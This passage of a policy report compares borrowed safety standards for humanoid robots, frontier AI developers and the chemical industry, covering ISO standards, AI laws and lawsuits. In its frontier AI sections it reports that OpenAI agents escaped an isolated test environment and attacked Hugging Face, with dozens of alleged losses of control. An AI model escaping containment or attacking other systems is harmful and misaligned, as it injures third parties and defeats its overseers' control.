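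Even so, closing a therapy chatbot may not be bad for safety. Joe Braidwood, a co-founder of Yara AI, shut down its chatbot in 2025 because he concluded that the technology was unsafe for people in crisis. "Not just inadequate. Dangerous," he wrote in a post quoted in Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). Whether Yara's former users are safer now depends on what they use instead, and this is as poorly documented for them as it is for Woebot's former users.

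## Humanoid robots and factory machine standards

Makers of humanoid robots, which often walk on two legs, borrow many of their safety rules from factories. The best known is ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, which engineers developed mainly for mechanical arms bolted to the floor. The standard is a natural starting point for a humanoid in a warehouse, but the current edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes household products and service robots in places open to the public.

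### How the factory rules work

The simplest protection is a fence. The arm can move at full speed behind it, and opening the gate stops the arm. When workers have to go inside to program the arm by hand, its speed is limited to 250 millimetres per second.

Without a fence, engineers have two main options. They can use sensors to track how far away people are and make the robot slow down and stop before it reaches them. They can also limit how hard the robot presses or strikes, using thresholds for each part of the body based on when contact starts to hurt. These thresholds carry over well to new machines because the amount of force a body part can tolerate doesn't depend on which machine applies it.

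An industrial robot also needs an emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, then cuts it.

In the United States, ISO 10218 is voluntary. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace law, has no standard specifically for robots. But employers must guard dangerous machines and protect workers from recognised hazards, and a widely used standard is good evidence of which hazards an industry recognises. Robot makers have even less choice when they supply large customers. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* explains that robots in fulfilment centres like those of Amazon and the logistics company GXO must pass an on-site audit by an OSHA-recognised laboratory.

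Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. In *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*, the company lists six older standards that it built Digit to comply with, including ISO 10218. Two of the others, ISO 12100 and ISO 13849, fit a humanoid fairly well because they assume no particular kind of machine. ISO 12100 tells a manufacturer how to identify and reduce a machine's hazards, and a competent risk assessment under it would identify the danger of the robot falling. ISO 13849 concerns the reliability of safety controls.

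### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

When a fixed arm loses power, brakes in its joints hold it still. A robot that balances on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so it may fall. The energy released depends on its mass, m, the strength of gravity, g, and the height of its centre of mass, h. For a 60 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground,

E = mgh = 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules

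A 7 kg bowling ball dropped from nearly eight metres would release about as much energy. If the robot fell on someone, the floor and the robot's own frame would absorb some of this energy. If the robot is 1.8 metres tall and topples like a rigid pole, its head reaches the floor at about 7.3 metres per second, 29 times the speed limit for an arm that someone is programming by hand. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.3 seconds, which gives someone nearby little time to move away.

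According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of the company's Digit robot initially had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller to protect people, but Digit would fall if the controller had trouble communicating with it, which created a new risk of injury.

Agility next gave Digit an internal safety controller, which can intervene if the main computer makes a bad decision, and a category 1 stop. When someone presses the stop button, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility still did not think this guaranteed the safety of people nearby, so it kept every deployed robot behind barriers.

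### Crouching and its failures

A balancing robot can make itself safer by crouching before it switches off. Lowering the 60 kg robot's centre of mass to 0.4 metres reduces the energy released in a fall to 235 joules, less than half the original amount. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is designed to work near people without barriers, and it stops or sits to avoid a collision. It drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, as Tangermann reported in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026).

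However, crouching requires working motors, sensors and software, and a fault in any of them may be the reason somebody pressed the button. The robot must also keep moving briefly after the stop command. If its arm has pinned someone against a shelf, lowering the body could worsen the injury, and a kneeling robot could come down on someone's foot. The robot may also be unable to crouch safely on a step or while carrying a heavy load, and Digit 5 can carry about 50 pounds.

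False alarms are a problem too. A robot that sits down whenever someone walks past gets little work done, so its owner has a reason to make it less sensitive. Uber faced the same trade-off when it delayed its test cars' emergency braking to avoid sudden stops.

A manufacturer can avoid much of the danger by using a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that legged humanoids are less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar wheeled machines. A fence also works if it is strong enough or far enough away to contain a fall. But Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said a customer could not put 150 robots in a warehouse and surround each with plexiglass. Agility has about $300 million in orders for its Digit robot but made only $1.8 million in revenue in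 2025, so it has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers.

There is little evidence yet about whether humanoid robots can work safely among people. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the safety functions of the controller in Agility's Digit meet "performance level d", which under ISO 13849 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, the rule of three, applied earlier to Woebot's trials, would only rule out rates above about one in 22,000 hours. The robots also worked behind barriers, so their record is weak evidence of how safe they are when people walk among them.

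A controller can be reliable enough to meet its required performance level and still not protect a person the vision system fails to notice. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in cars, has the same gap. Agility is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification on using AI in safety functions. It also plans to check Digit's software and AI components in a laboratory run by the chipmaker NVIDIA before final certification by a third party.

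Homes will be harder for humanoid robots than warehouses. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, cited in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), points to children, pets, clutter and changing light. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless car developers in collecting data on unexpected situations and learning from them. His company sells data services, so he has an interest in saying this, but humanoid makers have published nothing comparable to Waymo's crash record.

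### Writing ISO 25785-1

The proposal for a new standard, posted by the British trade association MTA, explains why existing standards do not cover a balancing robot in a factory.

| Standard | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Does not address the risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that need active control to balance |
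| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Does not address industrial workplaces |

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO says it covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. A second part will cover how to integrate the robots into a workplace.

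Agility proposed the standard and now helps to write it in a working group of ISO's robotics committee. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, another participant, describes meetings lasting several days in which manufacturers, safety engineers and other experts debate the wording. Development began in July 2025. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, which the committee's national members review before a wider vote. In September it was still unpublished and had no announced publication date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a guide for robot buyers.

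Agility may benefit if the finished standard resembles what Digit already does. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has also urged American policymakers to rely on voluntary, industry-led standards instead of binding regulation. Agility's role in the standard could become a case of legal endogeneity if courts or regulators later adopt it. But the company's influence is limited because its competitors and ISO's national members can object to a draft. Writing a useful standard also requires practical experience with robots that fall over, which Agility has.

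Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will not cover homes or places the public can freely enter. It will also exclude robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A company that sells a household humanoid will have to look to ISO 13482, whose new edition was in the final stage of approval in September.

China is writing its own standards faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the country's market regulator recently approved six national standards for humanoids, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings. The perception standard's code begins with GB/T, which marks it as voluntary. In August the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, covering safety, testing and performance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid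 robots* (2026).

Safety standards can take a long time to revise. The current edition of ISO 10218-1 came out in 2025, 14 years after the previous one. If the first standard for balancing robots requires a particular way of stopping, manufacturers may still be designing robots to stop that way long after engineers have found a better one.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI, a Californian company that investors valued at $39 billion in 2025, wants to put humanoid robots in homes as well as factories. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots were dangerous.

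According to Gruendel's complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for its robots when he arrived in 2024. He says he tested the Figure 02 robot in July 2025 and calculated that it could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

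Some of the allegations concern protections that factory standards would call for. Gruendel says that employees stood near the robots without the required barriers or reliable emergency stops, and that Figure dropped a project to certify an emergency stop. Kalil reports in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* that Gruendel also alleges the company removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked, and scaled back a safety plan after showing it to investors.

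Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his claims in court. Gruendel says he received a raise and a favourable review weeks before Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, and that the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. None of the claims had been tested at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), and no ruling on them seems to have been reported.

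The court may never decide whether the robots were safe, because Gruendel can win without proving that Figure violated ISO 10218 or any other robot standard. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG, explains that Gruendel is relying on California laws against retaliation. One protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Under another, a court presumes retaliation if an employer fires someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, although the employer can rebut this.

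If Gruendel's account is accurate, it also shows that a voluntary standard does little to help a safety team when executives do not want to follow it. Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed could win support for their work by pointing to a law. Gruendel could cite American workplace law when arguing for the protection of Figure's employees, but he had no comparable robot standard to cite for its future home customers.

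### Preparing for the EU Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive, which already sets safety requirements for machines. Le Fil Robotique notes that recent changes to the AI Act's timetable do not postpone the Regulation. It covers consumer machines as well as factory machines, so a company cannot avoid it by selling its humanoid for household use.

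A humanoid maker knows that the Regulation will bind it and when, so complying early makes sense whenever redesigning the robot later would cost more. It is less clear how to comply. As under the AI Act, the company could rely on a harmonised standard, but none fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid. Until one does, the company has to make its own case from a risk assessment, and older standards can support only parts of that case.

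Under both the Directive and the Regulation, an emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. This suits a balancing robot better than a rule requiring the power to be cut. A controlled crouch could meet the requirement, but a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, would not if it dropped a 60 kg robot on a bystander. Because European legislators defined the requirement by its purpose, they did not have to amend it for legged robots, whereas NHTSA is amending its brake pedal requirement for driverless cars.

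The Regulation also adds a requirement that an independent body, rather than the manufacturer, assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear how far this covers a model that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. The answer matters to Agility, which uses AI to detect people near Digit 5 and plans to expand in Europe from early 2027.

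## Frontier model developers and borrowed safety rules

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no obvious safety code to borrow, whereas a company that makes humanoid robots can start from a factory standard. The same model may explain how a virus spreads, write software and operate a web browser. Many older laws touch on one of these activities, but none was written for a product that does all three.

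### What developers take from older rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names several standards that the software industry used long before ChatGPT. OpenAI aligns its security programme with ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security, and with three related standards on cloud services and privacy. In a SOC 2 Type II evaluation, auditors also examine whether its controls worked over a period of time. These standards are voluntary, but large customers often insist on such evidence, which leaves OpenAI less free to ignore them.

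ISO 27001 is well suited to one of a frontier developer's problems, protecting model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company that follows the standard must identify and control the risks to its information, and this process is much the same for weights as for a customer list.

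But such standards were written mainly to keep intruders out, and a frontier model can also escape. OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, says that the company runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections, and lists this among its protections against insiders. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

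OpenAI does not claim in its framework to follow the rules for dangerous pathogens, nuclear materials or exports as a safety code, and Anthropic does not mention any of them in the announcement of its own compliance framework. Two documents do not show what every developer does, but there are good reasons why these laws would be hard to adopt as safety rules for AI.

US pathogen rules apply to laboratories that possess, use or ship listed organisms and toxins, and govern matters such as who may enter the room. Model developers have no such organisms, but OpenAI borrows a category from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to define its top biological tier. That tier includes any model that could help an expert create a threat comparable to a new pathogen in the agency's most dangerous class. The category gives OpenAI a measure of severity, but the rules attached to it do not help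 a developer decide which questions a model should refuse.

Nuclear secrecy law binds developers and makes it harder for them to test their models. OpenAI notes that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Engineers without clearance cannot check whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct. OpenAI builds its safeguards mostly against biological and chemical threats, and says it will consult national security officials about the rest.

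Export controls can become binding very quickly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the US government's response after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. An executive order in June 2026 created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. But on 12 June, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

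The directive needed no new statute, which is an advantage of using old law in an emergency. But it fitted the hazard badly, because nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model. A foreign hospital trying to secure its network would lose access, while an American criminal would keep it. A developer that had already built nationality checks would have found it easier to comply, but few would have had a safety reason to build them.

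AI developers can borrow risk management methods from older industries more easily than they can borrow rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) points out that fields such as aviation and medical devices have well-tested terms and practices for managing risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. An airline and an AI developer can both decide in advance how much risk they will accept and who can stop work. But the airline can also estimate many of its risks from decades of failure data, and nobody has comparable data on how often a model will deceive the people monitoring it.

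Standards written for AI can go out of date too. The Oxford group argues that the main AI risk standards are less suited to frontier models. It says committees designed them before general-purpose AI and update them less often than companies update their own policies. Anthropic is voluntarily certified to one AI standard, ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. This standard was written for AI, but it could come to resemble a legacy regime within a few years.

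### Obeying new laws written for frontier models

Much of what developers now call compliance concerns new AI law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers must publish a framework for managing risk and a report before releasing a new frontier model. They must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office and report critical safety incidents. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation.

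OpenAI (2026) said the framework it released on 28 May was meant to explain how its practices align with emerging legal requirements. The document serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as a public summary for the European Union's Code of Practice. OpenAI makes one subsidiary responsible for SB 53 and another, in Ireland, responsible for the Code.

The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For most of these, OpenAI defines three tiers of capability. In the middle tier for cyberattacks, a model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In the top tier, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help.

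Before release, OpenAI tests whether a model may have reached a new tier. A low score does not prove that it hasn't, because better prompting or tools might reveal more ability. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached the tier when it could not rule this out. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model without further safeguards. OpenAI makes this judgment itself, and it "may" consult outside experts but does not promise to.

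The part on manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. CSIS found that US state bills concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control, while the EU adds social harms such as large-scale manipulation. The Code probably led OpenAI to write about manipulation before the company knew how to measure it. This could be the start of useful work or an example of the symbolic compliance that Deng and colleagues describe.

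OpenAI keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic does the same with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it introduced in 2023 and calls its voluntary safety policy. Developers have a legal reason to keep two documents, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. The state could later accuse the developer of breaking any ambitious promise in that framework. A cautious lawyer would put the minimum in the compliance document and everything else in the voluntary one.

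### The EU Code and the delayed rules

The EU Code of Practice comes closer to anticipatory compliance. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The Code, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

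Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said other parts, especially those on copyright, would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal did not free it from the Act, since a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. The signatories gave up some flexibility in return for a clearer test, as we would expect from Baker and Raskolnikov's work on legal uncertainty. Meta seems to have thought the test was stricter than the law behind it. xAI signed the chapter on catastrophic risk but rejected the rest, which suggests that safety was not the main obstacle for every critic.

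Companies that prepared early for the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were less fortunate because the EU postponed those rules. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

How much this cost a company that complied early depends on whether its work keeps its value. Suppose the company spent €1 million to prepare for August 2026 and spends €200,000 a year to keep its records and checks up to date. If the rule takes effect 16 months late but otherwise unchanged, the initial work is still useful. At an 8% cost of capital, spending the €1 million 16 months early costs about €107,000. Upkeep over those months adds about €267,000, for a total of roughly €373,000, or 37% of the initial investment.

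The loss would be smaller if customers wanted the safeguards anyway, and larger if the final requirements differed from what the company built. Such a mismatch is a serious possibility because the detailed European standards were late. Many companies could have spent the money on mapping their systems and assigning responsibility, which they would need under almost any version of the rules, and put off more specific purchases.

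Companies that complied early may have made their users safer in the meantime, but that benefit does not appear in their accounts. Firms that waited saved money and will have more reason to doubt the EU's next deadline. Signatories of the Code avoided this loss because the EU left the duties for general-purpose models in force.

### Laws that give credit for voluntary standards

American states have found several ways to use voluntary standards without simply making them compulsory. The table draws on Fryc.

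| State | Treatment of recognised AI standards |
|---|---|
| Texas | Complying with one gives a developer or deployer a defence |
| California | Frontier developers must disclose whether and how far they use them |
| New York | Frontier developers must disclose how they handle them |
| Montana | Users of AI in critical infrastructure must have a risk framework that considers them |
| Colorado, original act | Deployers had to follow one, and compliance also gave a defence |

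A company gains most from compliance in Texas. California's approach gives outsiders information but guarantees the company no benefit. A developer in California could disclose that it uses no outside standard, but it might then have to explain this to customers and, after an accident, to a jury. In Colorado, a working group proposed removing the references to outside standards from the state's act.

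Pending bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further. They would shield a developer from product liability suits if it tested and audited its system according to industry best practice and filed a data sheet with the state attorney general. The data sheet would have to describe the training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Unlike a bare certificate, this filing would give the state something to check.

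These provisions may eventually reproduce the problem of old law, since a defence tied to today's AI standards will keep its legal value after the standards have fallen behind the models. Compliance also protects a company less if it knew that a danger remained. Fryc cites cases in which courts allowed punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, against manufacturers that had this knowledge, even though they had followed industry standards. Frontier developers publish a great deal about the dangers that remain in their models.

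### Asking one regime to count for another

Developers that face overlapping laws would like one set of commitments to satisfy them all. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, OpenAI proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A voluntary commitment to one government would then have served as a kind of safe harbour under another. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month without such a general exemption, although the law lets the state accept equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents.

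OpenAI later asked Congress for a single national framework. Its June 2026 proposal would write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism".

Anthropic takes a narrower view in a policy paper, arguing that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risk. Claims under other state statutes and the common law would survive, so a developer could comply with every law written for frontier models and still be sued under a much older law.

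Mutual recognition saves paperwork, but it works only where the two regimes cover the same hazards. A developer that met California's requirements would have done little about manipulation, and one that signed only the Code's safety chapter would have made no copyright commitments.

### The November 2026 lawsuits

In November 2026, plaintiffs brought two major cases against frontier developers in San Francisco Superior Court, both under general state law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The state's public nuisance statute, which protects rights shared by a whole community, dates from 1872.

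California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards from experimental models, testing them in a flawed environment and missing earlier signs that agents had escaped.

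The state also relies on OpenAI's statements about itself, alleging that the company assured the public it had strict controls and constant oversight but did not follow its own internal policies. The allegation resembles the Federal Trade Commission's case against BetterHelp, in which the company's claim to meet a standard became a source of liability. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the further allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

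In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The state had already alleged in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. No ruling seems to have been reported by early December.

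California wants up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be at most $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted each customer who saw a misleading statement. But California's more important demands are that OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and that the court order it to change how it tests models.

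General law can also cover events that the new definitions of catastrophe leave out. OpenAI's framework, like several state bills, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Hugging Face reported that the attackers accessed five customer datasets, which is serious but far below that threshold. Nuisance law has no such threshold, but OpenAI could learn little from it beforehand about how well it had to isolate its test environment, and a judge will have to decide that afterwards.

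Four nonprofit groups filed the other case on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They describe five practices as unlawful, including the pursuit of superintelligence and self-improving AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

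Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimating a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

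The nonprofits have a harder case than California. California must persuade a judge that one company handled particular tests badly, while the nonprofits want a judge to halt much of an industry because of harm that has mostly not happened. As private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general need not do. Even if the nonprofits lose, other companies may conclude that frank warnings are legally dangerous. Ramakrishnan has a similar worry, that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from disclosing risks.

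Neither case depends on a developer having ignored borrowed safety rules. A developer that had followed them could offer its compliance as evidence of reasonable conduct, but it would still have to answer for agents that attacked another company.

### Whether safety measures ward off regulation

Voluntary safety work can also help a developer prevent stricter rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. For example, a messaging company that encrypts its users' conversations cannot read them, so it avoids some of the burden of answering government demands for them. Yew and Judge classify safety evaluations as a way to change the law because they can steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

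In Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, a stricter California bill, Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of AI evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had similarly suggested in 2023 that governments focus on helping risk evaluation mature. The companies best placed to develop the tests could therefore cite the tests' immaturity as a reason for delay.

Yew and Judge do not argue that these techniques fail to protect people. An evaluation can find a dangerous capability and also help the company that ran it argue against a law. Judging the evaluation only by what it finds would overlook how it helps the company.

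Events in California give their argument some support. In September 2024, after strong industry opposition, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely. CSIS reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement, and that the proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. This is legal endogeneity at an earlier stage than usual, because company practice shaped the statutes before any court had interpreted them.

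The best reply is that voluntary practice gave legislators something they could pass. Anthropic supported SB 53 and argues that the law makes existing practices compulsory, so commitments cannot be "abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition grows. The law would then be useful even if it changed nothing at first, just as the prepaid card rule secured protections that most card companies already offered.

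The companies were also right that the science was immature. Two years after Amodei's comment, OpenAI still called its approach to manipulation exploratory, as well as all its loss-of-control tiers except those for self-improvement. If a 2024 statute had required particular tests, developers might have had to run poor ones for years.

That is a good reason not to write specific tests into law, but a weak reason to keep outsiders from checking whatever tests a company runs. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York dropped it too. Illinois kept it in SB 315, one of the state laws OpenAI wants to base a federal framework on. If developers still support that requirement when Congress drafts a bill, it will be much harder to argue that they favour only the rules they already follow.

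## Evidence from older industries on safety and lock-in

Most AI products are too new to show whether voluntary compliance prevents injuries, or how long firms keep it up. Chemical companies have followed voluntary codes since the late 1980s, and American plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions whether or not they follow one. Economists can therefore compare the companies that signed up with those that didn't. These codes show what firms do when nobody forces them to comply, although an industry association or a regulator wrote them for those firms, unlike the older laws that AI developers follow voluntarily.

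### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its codes contain more than 100 management practices on pollution, plant safety, emergencies and other subjects.

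Members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. A company could satisfy the pollution code by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked.

The study followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. It then calculated how much pollution to expect from each plant based on its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant on how far its pollution was above or below that figure.

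Dirtier companies were more likely to join, so members differed from non-members before the programme could have changed anything. This selection effect makes simple comparisons between the two groups unreliable. A dirty plant often has cheap improvements left to make, so it may clean up quickly even without the programme. King and Lenox therefore took account of each firm's starting emissions, size and public visibility.

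Members still improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on the researchers' scale, or about a ninth of the typical variation in firms' annual improvement. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is a weak test. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up members' progress is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

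The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the decade. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. A trade association that looked only at its own members' falling emissions could easily have credited its code with the decline.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt with selection differently and reached a harsher conclusion. It used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Among 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants. The average plant was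 cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of ordinary progress.

The same researchers found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution pushes a firm to join but does not affect accidents at its plants. That is debatable, because a firm under pressure from one regulator may become more careful in general. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

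Even without a safety code, a chemical company has good reasons to prevent explosions, which can destroy its plant and injure its workers, but much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code, may have worked where it gave companies guidance on doing something already in their interest. If so, a robot maker is more likely to benefit from an older technology's rule about fires in its own factory than from one about slow, hard-to-trace harm to its customers.

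### Whether outside audits explain the results

King and Lenox blamed the programme's lack of sanctions, which meant a company could join for the reputation and then make little effort. Members could also use participation as a kind of insurance, arguing after an accident that they had followed accepted practice.

Early checks found that most Responsible Care plants did not fully disclose policies that members were supposed to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that a campaign organisation phoned 192 plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about these policies. Only about 19 plants answered them all. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

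From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor and to renew the certification every three years. This gave researchers a good way to test whether the programme's problem had been a lack of audits. If it had, members should have started to improve faster than non-members once the requirement began.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made this comparison for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. These results don't prove that the effect was zero, particularly for accidents, which are rare, but together they are evidence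 against the idea that adding an auditor is enough.

Audits look more effective in studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A company can declare that it meets the standard, but it needs an outside auditor to be certified. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance record.

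Selection may explain part of this contrast. A company that seeks an ISO 14001 certificate chooses to be audited, which a careless company might avoid. The chemical association imposed audits on firms that were already members, so its certificate was a weaker sign that a firm was careful. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this, but a researcher can't fully observe how much a plant's managers care about pollution.

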